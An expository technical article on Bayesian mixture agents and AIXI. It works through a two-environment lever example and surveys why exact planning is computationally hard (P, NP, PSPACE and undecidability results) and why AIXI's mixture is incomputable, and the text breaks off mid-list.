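# Bayesian mixture agents: why exact planning is intractable, and how far ahead to plan

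## What a Bayesian mixture agent is asked to compute

A Bayesian mixture agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that must act without knowing which world it is in. It starts with a list of candidate worlds, assigns each a probability, and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. At every step, it takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over the list. The model belongs to Bayesian reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards and keep explicit probabilities over what they do not know. Its most general form is AIXI, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000, whose list contains every world that a computer program can generate.

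The rule for choosing an action fits on one line, but calculating its answer is very hard even for quite modest lists of candidates, and no program can do it exactly for AIXI's list. The rule also doesn't specify how far into the future reward counts. Somebody has to decide that, and the decision changes what the agent does. For example, an agent with no last step and no preference for earlier reward can put off its reward forever.

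### The loop of actions and percepts

At each step t, the agent takes an action a_t, and then the environment returns a percept e_t. A percept consists of an observation (anything the agent can sense, such as a camera image) and a reward r_t, which is a number. The *history* is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. An *environment* gives a probability for each possible percept after every history and action.

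The environment need not be simple or repeat itself, and its inner workings need not be visible to the agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adds only some technical assumptions, mainly that there are finitely many actions and percepts and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. These keep the sums finite and ensure that a best policy exists.

The *value* of a policy in an environment is the average total reward r_1 + … + r_m it earns there, where m is the *lifetime*, the last step at which reward counts. The sum covers the whole lifetime because an agent that considers only the next reward can act badly, even though that reward is much easier to predict. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the example of an agent that plays one chess game after another and receives a reward of 1 only when it wins. If it looks only one move ahead, it has almost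 no basis for choosing a move until the last move of the game, so it plays terribly.

### The mixture and its weights

If the agent knew the true environment, which the literature writes as μ, it could simply look for the policy with the highest value in μ. It does not know μ. What it has is a class of candidates, each written ν, and a positive weight w_ν for each, with all the weights adding up to 1. The *Bayesian mixture* ξ is their weighted average:

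ξ = Σ_ν w_ν ν

So the probability that ξ gives to a string of percepts, for given actions, is the average of the probabilities that the candidates give to it. In Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, the weight w_ν stands for the agent's degree of belief, before any evidence, that ν is the true environment. After some history the weight becomes

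new weight of ν = w_ν × (probability of the percepts so far under ν) / (probability of the percepts so far under ξ)

This is Bayes' rule. The actions appear in both probabilities only as conditions, so the agent's evidence about the environment comes only from the replies, not from its own choices.

Most of what follows uses one small example. At each step the agent can either take a guaranteed reward of 0.55 or pull a lever that gives a reward of 1 or 0. There are two candidate environments, ν1 and ν2, each with a starting weight of 0.5. The lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in ν1 and 0.1 in ν2.

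Suppose that the agent pulls and the lever pays. Multiplying each weight by the probability of that result gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for ν1 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for ν2. Their sum, 0.5, is the probability that ξ gave to the payout, and dividing by it yields new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Two more pulls, one lucky and one not, move the weights like this:

| After | Weight of ν1 | Weight of ν2 | Probability under ξ that the next pull pays |
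|---|---|---|---|
| no pulls | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a payout | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| a second payout | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.89 |
| then nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |

Taking the certain payment doesn't change the weights, since both candidates predict it equally well. A single failed pull lowers ν1's weight without ruling it out. Leike points out that one wrong prediction would rule out a deterministic candidate.

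The last column shows one source of difficulty in planning with the mixture. Under each candidate, the lever pays out with a fixed probability, but under the mixture that probability depends on the history. After two payouts, the next pull has a 0.89 chance of paying out. After a failure followed by a payout, the chance is only 0.5, although the most recent action and percept are the same in both cases. An agent that plans with ξ therefore has to keep track of the past even when no candidate requires it.

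### Choosing an action: expectimax

The agent now treats ξ as if it were the environment and looks for the policy with the highest value in it, the *Bayes-optimal policy*. Written out for lifetime m, with h for the history so far, the action at step t is

a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e_t … e_m | h, a_t … a_m)

The expression is easiest to read from right to left. The factor ξ(…) is the probability, under the mixture with its current weights, of a particular sequence of future percepts if the agent takes a particular sequence of actions. The bracket before it is the reward the agent would receive in that future. The innermost sum Σ_{e_m} averages over the last percept, and the maximum to its left picks the best last action, given everything that will have happened by then. The next pair does the same for the step before, and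 so on back to the present. The leftmost operator is "arg max" instead of "max" because the agent now needs the action itself, not its value. Computer scientists call this alternation of maxima and expectations *expectimax*.

Because the maxima and sums alternate, each later action can depend on the percepts that come before it. If all the maxima came before all the sums, the formula would give the best fixed sequence of actions, and the agent would carry it out regardless of what it saw.

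Take the lever example with m = 2 and start from the last step. If the first pull has paid, the lever is worth 0.82 at the second step and beats the certain payment. If it has failed, the lever is worth only 0.18 and the agent does better to take the 0.55. Each result has probability 0.5 under ξ, so pulling first is worth

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.185

If the agent takes the certain payment first, it learns nothing, so the lever is still worth 0.5 at the second step. The agent then takes the certain payment again, for a total of 1.10. Expectimax therefore pulls the lever first. If the agent had to choose both actions in advance, its best choice would be to take the certain payment twice, for 1.10. Pulling the lever first is worthwhile because the agent can choose its second action after seeing the result.

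### Exploration without a separate rule

The agent pulls the lever first, even though the lever's expected reward on that step is 0.5, against 0.55 for the alternative. Pulling it loses 0.05 on the first step but raises the expected reward of the second from 0.55 to 0.685, because the agent will know more when it makes its second choice. Information has value in the formula without a separate term for curiosity, because the later maxima come after the percepts, and a maximum over better-informed choices is higher on average.

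Many practical learning algorithms handle exploration differently, for instance by adding a novelty bonus to the reward. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) stress in *From AGI to ASI* that a mixture agent, by contrast, explores only where it expects the knowledge to be useful, and stops once it is sure enough. If the lever in the example instead paid with probability 0.5 in ν1 and 0.1 in ν2, a pull would still be informative, but no result could make the lever better than the certain payment. The agent would therefore never pull it unless given a large enough novelty bonus.

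None of this makes the agent's exploration right for the world it happens to be in. It is right on average over the candidates, at the weights the agent started with. The value of any policy under the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the candidates, and for the original lever with m = 2 three of the possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Value in ν1 | Value in ν2 | Value under ξ |
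|---|---|---|---|
| Certain payment twice | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Lever twice | 1.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Lever, then again only if it paid | 1.765 | 0.605 | 1.185 |

The Bayes-optimal policy, in the bottom row, is not the best one in either environment. Hutter proved that no other policy can do at least as well in every candidate environment and strictly better in at least one. That guarantee is fairly weak, and the policies in the first two rows meet it too.

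### Simpler environments, and ways of counting time

Most work in reinforcement learning deals with narrower classes of environment than the one above. In a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state, which the agent can see, and its action. Each of the two lever environments is an MDP with a single state. Their mixture is not an MDP, for the reason shown in the weights table, and Hutter notes that the same is true of mixtures of MDPs in general. A *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, also has states, but the agent sees only percepts that depend on the state and has to infer the state from them.

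A *discount function* is a more flexible way than a lifetime to specify how much the future counts. It gives a weight γ_t to reward at time t, and the agent maximises the expected sum of γ_t r_t. A lifetime is the special case in which γ_t is 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards. The remaining weight is Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + …, and dividing by it puts values back on a scale from 0 to 1 without changing which policy is best.

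With discounting there may be no last step, but rewards beyond some point matter very little. The *effective horizon* is the smallest number of steps k for which Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t is at most ε, a small fraction that the designer picks. If the weight shrinks by one per cent at each step and ε is 0.01, the effective horizon is 459 steps. Leike shows that cutting the calculation off at that point changes the value of any policy by at most ε.

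### AIμ and AIXI

Hutter's theory consists of two agents that use the same formula. The first, AIμ, has the true environment μ where the formula above has ξ. It is given the environment's rules, including the probabilities of any random events, so it only has to plan. Hutter introduced AIμ in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and said it was not new, since it restates the theory of sequential decisions that Richard Bellman and others developed in the 1950s. AIμ serves as a benchmark for the mixture agent. In the lever example, AIμ would earn 1.80 if ν1 is the true environment and 1.10 if ν2 is, which averages to 1.45. The mixture agent's 1.185 is 0.265 lower because it isn't told which environment is the true one.

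The loss can be far larger. Hutter's 2003 paper describes a pair of environments in which the first action determines every later reward. One action leads to a reward of 1 at every step for the rest of the agent's life and the other to a reward of 0, and the environments differ only in which action is which. AIμ earns m in both. Any single deterministic policy earns m in one and nothing in the other, so a mixture agent that guesses wrong never recovers, however well it reasons.

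The second agent is AIXI, which the earliest papers call AIξ. It keeps the mixture but widens the class of candidates to every environment that a program can generate. A program of length ℓ bits gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Hutter took this weighting from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in the 1960s for predicting sequences that the predictor cannot influence. AIXI adds actions to Solomonoff's predictor and puts the result into Bellman's planning problem. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, gives the construction in a few pages. The longer exposition of 2003, published as a book chapter in 2007, applies it to games, prediction, optimisation and supervised learning.

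Hutter expected AIXI to be optimal in a strong sense, but he supported this claim with arguments rather than a theorem. One argument is an analogy with slot machines whose odds are unknown. The usual Bayesian solution to that problem spreads its prior belief evenly over the possible odds and maximises expected reward, and it is widely accepted as optimal by construction. AIXI does the same with programs in place of odds.

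### Two things the formula leaves open

Hutter saw no difficulty in principle with computing the formula as long as the environment is known and computable and the actions, percepts and lifetime are all finite, since the calculation then has finitely many terms. But the number of possible futures multiplies with every further step. Planning algorithms usually save work by solving each state once and reusing the answer when that state recurs. That doesn't help here, because in general only the complete history can serve as a state, and no history occurs twice. With AIXI's class of candidate environments, even the probabilities under ξ cannot be computed exactly.

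The other open question is which horizon m to use. In the lever example, with the same evidence and weights, the agent takes the certain payment if m = 1 and pulls the lever if m = 2. Hutter called the horizon the "only significant arbitrariness" in AIXI. The initial weights now seem to be another, since Leike later showed that an unlucky choice of them can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Genewein and colleagues still list the horizon, or a discounting scheme in its place, among the things one has to specify before AIXI is defined. In 2003 Hutter was unsure how much the choice of horizon matters. He thought that any sufficiently large and simple number might do, and suggested 2^(2^16), but also that the choice might turn out to be a central problem for planning in any AI system.

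## Why planning against a mixture is hard even for small classes

Expectimax, taken literally, visits every possible history. With two actions and two percepts, each step can go four ways, so 20 steps give 4^20 histories, about 1.1 × 10^12. A computer that processes a billion histories a second would need 18 minutes to choose its first action when planning 20 steps ahead, and 38 million years when planning 40. The effective horizon of 459 steps, which came from discounting by one per cent a step, would give about 10^276 histories.

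These numbers don't show that the problem is hard, because expectimax might just be an inefficient way to solve it. An agent in a known MDP faces just as many possible futures, but computers can plan in known MDPs quickly by using a shortcut that fails for a mixture.

### The shortcut for a known MDP

The shortcut is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. Write V_k(s) for the highest expected total reward that an agent can still collect from state s with k steps left. With no steps left this is 0, and for larger k

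V_k(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s') ]

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward of action a in state s, and P(s' | s, a) is the probability that state s' comes next. The computer fills in V_1 for every state, then V_2 from V_1, and so on up to V_m. With S states and A actions this takes about m × S² × A multiplications, which is 4,000 for 20 steps, ten states and two actions. Dimitrakakis (2018) notes in *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* that the time is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions.

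The method needs only one entry per state because two histories that end in the same state have the same future, so the same actions are best after both.

In a mixture of MDPs, the best action can depend on the history as well as the current state. In the two-step lever example, the best second action depends on whether the first pull paid, even though the visible state is the same either way. So the table needs an entry for every combination of state and belief, and in the worst case each history leads to a different belief.

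One can also describe the mixture as a single POMDP by adding to each state a hidden label that records which candidate the agent is in. The label is drawn at the start according to the weights and never changes. A list of n MDPs with S states each becomes a POMDP with n × S states.

### When counts can replace the history

Different histories can lead to the same belief. In the lever example, each payout multiplies the odds of ν1 against ν2 by nine, and each failure divides them by nine. The belief therefore depends only on the number of payouts minus the number of failures, so there are at most 41 beliefs over 20 steps.

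The agent might instead face two levers, each with a fixed but unknown probability of paying, which could be any number between 0 and 1. Because the probabilities are fixed, the order of the results still doesn't matter, and the agent needs only four counts: the payouts and failures of each lever. Over 20 steps these counts add up to at most 20, so there are C(24, 4) = 10,626 possible combinations. The computer can run the same backward calculation as before with count vectors in place of states, handling about ten thousand cases instead of a million million. If the agent starts out thinking every probability equally likely, then a lever with w payouts in n pulls pays next time with probability (w + 1)/(n + 2).

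In general, m steps and d counters give C(m + d, d) count vectors. With d fixed, this is a polynomial in m, so longer lifetimes are feasible. Two levers need four counters, which give about 4.6 million vectors over 100 steps. But ten levers need 20 counters, which give 1.4 × 10^11 vectors over only 20 steps.

### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

The same idea works when actions also move the agent between states. The agent sees its state but doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, which takes S²A counters for S states and A actions. The *Bayes-adaptive MDP* is the MDP whose states are pairs of a visible state and a belief. Here the counts summarise the belief. Asmuth and Littman (2012), in *Learning is planning*, credit the construction to Michael Duff's work of the early 2000s.

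The usual starting belief is a *Dirichlet prior*, which amounts to starting each counter at some positive number instead of zero. If the counters for an action in some state start at 1 for each of two possible next states, and the agent has since seen three transitions to the first and one to the second, it gives the first a probability of 4/6. After each transition, the counter for the observed outcome goes up by one, so the agent can predict exactly how each possible outcome would change the counters. The agent therefore knows this larger MDP completely, because the counters in its state represent the uncertainty about the world. An optimal policy for the larger MDP is a Bayes-optimal policy for the original problem.

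The number of possible counts can still be very large. With five states and two actions there are 50 counters, which can take up to C(70, 20), or about 1.6 × 10^17, combinations of values over 20 steps. That is only about 600 times smaller than the number of histories, 10^20. Counting saves a lot when the agent repeatedly passes through the same few situations, but little when there are more counters than steps.

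Counts also suffice for a finite list of candidate MDPs. Each candidate gives a history a probability that is a product of transition probabilities, and the order of the factors makes no difference. Lee, Choudhury and colleagues (2018), in *Bayes-CPACE*, write this case with the belief itself, a list b of the current weights. Their equation, for k remaining steps and without discounting, becomes

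V_k(s, b) = max_a [ R(s, b, a) + Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, b, a) · V_{k−1}(s', b') ]

where R and P are averages over the candidates at weights b, and b' is what Bayes' rule makes of b after the move to s'. It is the equation for a known MDP with one more argument, and all the extra work comes from the number of different b that can arise. For candidates that aren't MDPs, even counts can fail, because an environment may respond differently to the same events in a different order.

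### The Gittins index

Exact planning stays tractable for one family of problems, even with many counters. The agent faces several levers and pulls exactly one at each step, and the other levers stay as they are. Its starting beliefs about the levers are independent, so pulling one reveals nothing about another. Rewards count forever, discounted by the same factor at every step. John Gittins proved in the 1970s that under these conditions the agent can act Bayes-optimally by scoring each lever separately and pulling the one with the highest score at each step.

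The score is the *Gittins index*, which is defined using a problem where the agent has only this lever and a guaranteed payment per step. The agent can switch from the lever to the payment at any time, but never back. The index is the payment at which the agent is indifferent between starting on the lever and taking the payment immediately.

For the lever in the running example, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the agent on the edge of indifference would pull until failures first outnumber payouts. The number of pulls before that point, each weighted by its discount, averages 9.02 in ν1 and 1.20 in ν2. The index is the expected discounted reward over those pulls divided by the expected discounted number of them:

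(0.9 × 9.02 + 0.1 × 1.20) / (9.02 + 1.20) = 0.806

A lever whose next pull is worth 0.5 on average is therefore worth trying instead of taking any certain payment below 0.806. The threshold is higher than 0.5 because the agent can keep pulling the lever if it turns out well and switch if it doesn't.

Scoring ten levers takes ten times as long as scoring one, whereas the table of counts grew from thousands of entries to a hundred billion. But the index rule is optimal only under strict conditions. It is generally not optimal when the lifetime is fixed. If one unknown fact sets the odds of two levers, pulling either gives evidence about both, and separate scores don't account for that. When actions change the state, the problem is no longer a choice among separate levers. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly treats the Gittins index as the Bayesian solution for levers and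 the Bayes-adaptive MDP as its counterpart for MDPs.

### P, NP and PSPACE

The methods described so far are slow. To show that every method is slow, complexity theorists turn planning into a yes-or-no question: given a description of the problem, a lifetime m and a number B, is there a policy with value at least B? They then ask how the time or memory needed to answer it grows with the length of the description.

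*P* is the class of questions a computer can answer in polynomial time. *NP* is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the certificate takes far longer. *PSPACE* is the class of questions a computer can answer with polynomial memory and no limit on time. Everything in P is in NP, and everything in NP is in PSPACE. Most researchers believe these are three different classes, but nobody has proved even that P and PSPACE differ. A problem is *hard* for a class if one can translate every problem in the class into it in polynomial time, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore yield one for every problem in PSPACE, including all of NP.

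Memory isn't the obstacle, because expectimax can search the tree one branch at a time, storing only the current path and a running total at each level. For the tree of 10^12 histories, that means storing 20 levels. Planning with a fixed lifetime in a POMDP is therefore in PSPACE, provided that a lifetime of m adds m to the length of the problem description, rather than just the number of digits in m. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use this convention in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* and know of no result for a lifetime written in digits.

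*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that planning in a known MDP is P-complete, whether the agent has a fixed lifetime, discounts, or maximises its long-run average reward. Such problems can be solved in polynomial time, but using many processors probably doesn't make them much faster to solve. If the agent sees only part of its state, planning over a fixed lifetime is PSPACE-complete. If it sees nothing, the problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a policy is then a list of m actions, which can be checked in polynomial time.

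They also considered doing all the computing beforehand and giving the agent a finished policy, which most likely fails too. Even after unlimited advance computation, there is in general no way to store an optimal policy so that an agent with polynomial time and memory can follow it.

### From a logical formula to a mixture

The proof for POMDPs translates logical formulas into planning problems. A *quantified Boolean formula* has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses, such as "x or not y", all of which must hold. A sequence of quantifiers precedes the clauses, such as "there is a value of x such that, for every value of y, there is a value of z". The formula works like a game in which one player picks the "there is" variables and an opponent picks the "for every" variables, in order. Deciding whether the first player can always make all the clauses true is the standard PSPACE-complete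 problem.

Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, describe how Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis turned this game into a POMDP. The POMDP starts with a randomly chosen clause, which the agent never learns. The variables then get their values in order, with the agent choosing the "there is" variables and coin tosses deciding the others. The agent sees all the values. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 at the end if the secret clause is true, and 0 otherwise. To be certain of the reward, it has to make every clause true for every sequence of coin tosses, because any clause might be the secret one. So the formula is true exactly when some policy has an expected reward of 1.

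A small change turns this POMDP into a mixture of ordinary MDPs. The episode now ends with a reward of 1 as soon as the secret clause becomes true, or with a reward of 0 if the variables run out first. While the episode lasts, the clause is not yet true, so the state only needs to include the next variable and the result of the last coin flip, both of which the agent can see. The early ending doesn't help the agent, because it can already work out from the values so far which clauses are true. This gives one small MDP per clause, all with equal weight.

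Suppose the clauses are "x or y" and "not x or not y", and a coin decides y. If the coin is flipped first, the agent gives x the opposite value, both clauses hold, and the policy is worth 1. If the agent has to choose x first, making x true satisfies the first clause, but the second fails if y comes out true. The second clause is the secret one with probability 1/2 and y is true with probability 1/2, so this choice is worth 3/4. Making x false is also worth 3/4. An agent that knew the secret clause would get 1 in either order by setting x to satisfy it.

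Planning for a weighted list of fully observable MDPs is therefore PSPACE-hard, even when the weights are equal and each MDP is easy to solve on its own. Because the list is also a POMDP of modest size, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Such lists are also called multi-model MDPs or latent MDPs.

### When only the agent's knowledge changes

The states in that construction's MDPs still change, because they track the position in the list of variables. Removing these changing states doesn't make the problem easy. *Purely Epistemic Markov Decision Processes* (Sabbadin, Lang and Ravoanjanahary, 2007) studies problems in which actions can only gather information about the world, not change it. Diagnosis is a typical case. A doctor orders tests to find out which disease a patient has, and the tests don't change the disease. Each possible state of the world corresponds to one candidate environment,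 and the true one stays fixed, as it does for a Bayesian mixture agent.

Sabbadin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a good enough policy exists over a short horizon is PSPACE-complete here too. The difficulty can therefore come entirely from choosing which test to run next, given the results so far. Unlike separate levers, the tests can all bear on the same unknown fact, so we have no reason to expect that we can score each one separately.

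With reliable observations the problem becomes NP-complete, so a good plan is easy to check. But they also proved that, even in this case, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within any bounded ratio of the best one. The proof presumably relies on the usual assumption that P and NP differ.

### Which classes stay in NP

Noise-free candidates are part of a wider pattern, which two 2026 papers show by studying the worst case. Both consider lists of POMDPs without weights. Unlike a Bayesian mixture agent, the agent in these papers seeks the policy with the highest value in its least favourable candidate. In the lever example with m = 2, the Bayesian agent pulls first, but a worst-case agent takes the certain payment twice, which guarantees it 1.10, because any pull would lower its expected reward in ν2.

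A worst-case agent may also have to toss a coin. In the two environments from earlier, where the first action decides every later reward, a fixed choice guarantees no reward, while a coin toss guarantees an expected reward of m/2. A Bayesian agent never gains by tossing a coin, since the average value of several policies can't exceed the value of the best of them.

Brice and colleagues showed that the worst-case problem for a list of POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, like the problem for one POMDP, even though the agent may need to randomise. The randomness stays manageable because, with n candidates, the agent never needs to randomise over more than n deterministic policies.

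The minimax theorem of game theory implies that the best value the agent can guarantee in the worst case equals the Bayes-optimal value under the least favourable mixture weights. Bovy and colleagues use this equality to find out for which narrower classes planning remains in NP when a list of possible environments replaces the single known one. Their condition is *closure under hidden mixtures*. A class is closed if an agent that faces an environment drawn at random from the class, without being told which, is always in the same situation as if it faced a single, larger environment of that class.

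Blind MDPs, in which the agent sees nothing, are closed because the agent still sees nothing when it doesn't know its environment, so its policy is still a list of actions. POMDPs with deterministic transitions and observations are also closed, because the random draw can be absorbed into an unknown starting state. Each possible starting state then produces exactly one history under a given deterministic policy. The policy needs at most m instructions for each starting state, so it is short enough to be a certificate. For the worst case, Bovy and colleagues guess n such policies and use a linear program to check whether some randomisation over them guarantees B.

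MDPs are not closed, as the lever showed, and for them the jump is the largest:

| Class | Closed under hidden mixtures? | One known environment | Worst case over a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPs | no | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Blind MDPs | yes | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Deterministic POMDPs | yes | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| MDPs whose state shows only now and then | no | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
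| All POMDPs | yes | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The last two columns assign no weights to the candidates, so they don't describe a Bayesian agent. The closure condition does apply directly to one, because a Bayesian mixture is such a hidden random draw. Planning is therefore in NP for a Bayesian agent with a list of blind MDPs or of deterministic POMDPs. With a list of MDPs, planning is PSPACE-complete, by the argument from clauses above.

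The worst case is hard even when the MDPs differ only slightly. Bovy and colleagues proved PSPACE-hardness for lists of MDPs that have identical transitions and rewards and differ only in the labels the agent sees on the states. Although every state has its own label within each candidate, shuffling the labels between candidates can hide what the agent most needs to know.

Restricting the policy lowers the complexity of planning in a single POMDP, and so in a Bayesian mixture of MDPs, from PSPACE to NP. If the agent may use only the time and its latest observation, or a memory of fixed, polynomial size, the policy fits into a short table and again serves as a certificate. The restriction reduces the agent's reward because it rules out policies that use more of the past. Complexity also depends on how the environment is described. In *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon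 Markov Decision Process Problems* (1997), Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues analyzed the combinations of policy type and description and found problems complete for classes from logarithmic to exponential space. The hardest of these problems are provably intractable, without any assumption about P and NP.

### Without a last step

A fixed lifetime keeps the tree finite. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that with discounting and no last step, the exact problem for POMDPs is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer correctly, for every POMDP and every B, whether some policy is worth at least B. Brice and colleagues give this as the reason exact guarantees are limited to finite horizons.

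An approximate answer is still computable because late rewards have little weight. For a discount factor γ and rewards between 0 and 1, Dimitrakakis bounds the error from ignoring everything after k steps by γ^k/(1 − γ). A program can therefore approximate the optimal value to any desired accuracy by looking further ahead. But it may never determine whether the value reaches B, because if the two are equal, every finite calculation leaves open the possibility that the value is slightly below B.

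A computable plan can still take too much computation to find, however. With a discount of one per cent a step, each tenfold gain in precision requires looking another 229 steps ahead. In a tree with four branches per step, those extra steps multiply the work by about 10^138.

The undecidability theorem also applies to mixtures of POMDPs, because a single POMDP is a mixture with one candidate. It doesn't settle the case of mixtures of fully observable MDPs, because they are only a special kind of POMDP.

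### When the weights themselves are hard to compute

So far we have assumed that the agent can look up a percept's probability under each candidate. But often it has only a simulator, a program that produces percepts from random bits. To find a percept's exact probability, it would have to count the strings of random bits that produce it.

Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, shows that this can be a problem even for an agent that has just one decision to make. The possible states of the world, the actions and the payoffs are few and fixed. The agent receives one signal, knows the program that generated it, and has to choose the action with the highest expected payoff. No polynomial-time method can do this for all such programs unless a single action is best in every state, in which case the signal doesn't matter. The result assumes that P differs from PP, a class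 whose typical problem is to decide whether more than half of all possible inputs make a formula true. The hard cases need only two possible signals. They place the agent's belief so close to the point where its best action changes that a tiny difference in probability determines which action is best.

Accepting less than the best payoff does not make planning tractable if the agent must do well after every signal. If P ≠ NP, no efficient deterministic method can guarantee a larger fraction of the best payoff than the agent could secure by ignoring the signal. Efficient methods become possible only when the agent may fail occasionally and the number of possible signals has a known polynomial bound. The agent can then run the simulator many times and base its choice on the observed frequencies.

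### What worst-case hardness leaves open

A PSPACE-completeness result is about a whole family of problems as they grow, so most members of the family could still be easy. For fixed numbers of states, actions and possible rewards, the number of count vectors grows only polynomially with the lifetime, and updating the weights takes time proportional to the length of the list of candidates. A longer list or a longer lifetime is therefore not enough to make a mixture of MDPs intractable. The number of states or actions must also grow, as the number of states does in the construction from formulas and the number of available tests may in diagnosis.

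That construction also depends on extreme precision. With 50 clauses and 20 coins, a false formula may fail for only one clause and one outcome of the coins, and the best policy's value is then about 2 × 10^−8 below 1. An agent that only has to come within one per cent of the best value can ignore that difference. So the argument from formulas doesn't by itself rule out good approximations, though the result of Sabbadin and colleagues on bounded ratios does rule out one kind of general method. Asmuth and Littman likewise call it intractable in general to choose an action at every step whose value is within ε of the Bayes-optimal one.

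They hold that an agent can often meet a weaker standard, which is to be approximately Bayes-optimal at all but a polynomial number of steps. Their method does this by sampling possible futures, provided that the planner would do well within its computing budget if given the true MDP and that a moderate number of observations is enough to learn each transition accurately.

This standard counts bad steps but ignores how much expected reward each one loses. Suppose the agent assigns weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to the two environments where the first action determines the total reward. If it takes the less promising action, it gives up 0.8m in expected reward. Its later actions make no difference, so it is Bayes-optimal at every later step and has taken only one bad step.

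## What changes when the mixture contains every computable environment

Expectimax can find the best action, given enough time, if the mixture contains finitely many environments, their probabilities are computable, and the planning horizon is finite. It can't do this for AIXI, however long it runs, because no computer can calculate the probabilities of AIXI's mixture exactly.

### Programs that stop producing percepts

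On AIXI's list, an environment is a program that reads the agent's actions and prints a percept after each one. Some programs get stuck after an action, computing forever without printing anything. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no general method can tell which programs will do this. If a computer can generate a list that includes every program that never gets stuck, the list must therefore also include some that do.

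Suppose the list had only two programs, each with a weight of 0.5. One prints the percept 0 at every step. The other prints 0 once and never prints again. The mixture gives probability 1 to a first percept of 0 and probability 0.5 to a second 0. It gives no probability to any other second percept, so the probabilities for the second percept add up to 0.5 instead of 1.

A function with such gaps is a *semimeasure*. The probability of the percepts so far may be larger than the sum of the probabilities of all their continuations:

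ν(e_1 … e_t | a_1 … a_t) ≥ Σ_{e_{t+1}} ν(e_1 … e_{t+1} | a_1 … a_{t+1})

For a *measure*, an ordinary probability distribution, the two sides are always equal. The difference between them is called the *semimeasure loss*. AIXI's mixture ξ, the *universal semimeasure*, has losses because stuck programs contribute to it.

### Approximation from below

A computer can estimate the probability that ξ assigns to some percepts, given the actions, by running all the programs in rotation. It runs one step of the first program, then one more step of the first and one of the second, and so on. Whenever a program of length ℓ has printed exactly these percepts in response to these actions, the computer adds 2^(−ℓ) to a running total. The total never falls, and it converges to that probability. A function that a computer can approach in this way is *lower semicomputable*.

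The computer can't work out how far the total still is from its limit. A ten-bit program that has printed nothing for a billion steps might print the right percept on the next step and add 2^(−10) (about 0.001) to the total, or it might never print anything.

This problem would not arise with a measure. The probabilities of all percept sequences of a given length would add up to 1, so once the running totals added up to 0.99, none of them could rise by more than 0.01. With a semimeasure, their sum may stay at 0.99 forever because the last 0.01 is the weight of stuck programs.

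No algorithm can compute the mixture exactly. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, give a short proof for Solomonoff's predictor, which is the same kind of mixture without actions. Suppose a program could compute the mixture's predictions. A second program could then use the first to print, at every step, a bit to which the mixture gives a probability of at most 1/2. The mixture would therefore give the first t of these bits a probability of at most 2^(−t). But the mixture includes the second program. If that program is 100 bits long, the mixture always gives its output a probability of at least 2^(−100), which contradicts the upper bound of 2^(−101) after 101 bits.

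Predicting the next percept is harder still, because it requires dividing one running total by another. If the total is 0.30 for the past followed by that percept and 0.40 for the past alone, the estimate is 0.75. If a slow program then adds 0.10 to only the second total, the estimate falls to 0.60. These estimates converge, but they can rise or fall before they do.

Rescaling the predictions at each step so that they add up to 1 removes the gaps. The rescaled mixture is a measure and predicts just as well, but a computer can no longer approach it from below. Leike and Hutter show that counting only the programs that never get stuck makes matters worse. For some programming languages, no computer can produce estimates that converge to the resulting mixture.

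### The arithmetical hierarchy

The *arithmetical hierarchy* uses the logical form of yes-or-no questions to rank how far they lie beyond what computers can solve. Each question begins with alternating "there is" and "for every" quantifiers, followed by a condition that a program can check. The quantified Boolean formulas used to prove planning hard have the same form, but here the variables stand for whole numbers of any size, so a search through their values may never end.

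For example, "does program p ever stop?" means "is there a number k such that p stops within k steps?" This question has one quantifier, "there is", so it is in the class Σ1. A computer can confirm a "yes" by running p, but no method can confirm every "no". "Does program p print percepts forever?" means "for every n, is there a k such that p prints at least n percepts within k steps?" This question has two quantifiers and starts with "for every", so it is in Π2.

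In general, Σn contains the questions with n alternating quantifiers that start with "there is", and Πn those that start with "for every". Δn contains the questions that one can write in both forms. Two of these levels matter most here:

- Δ1 contains the *computable* questions, which a program can answer and then stop.
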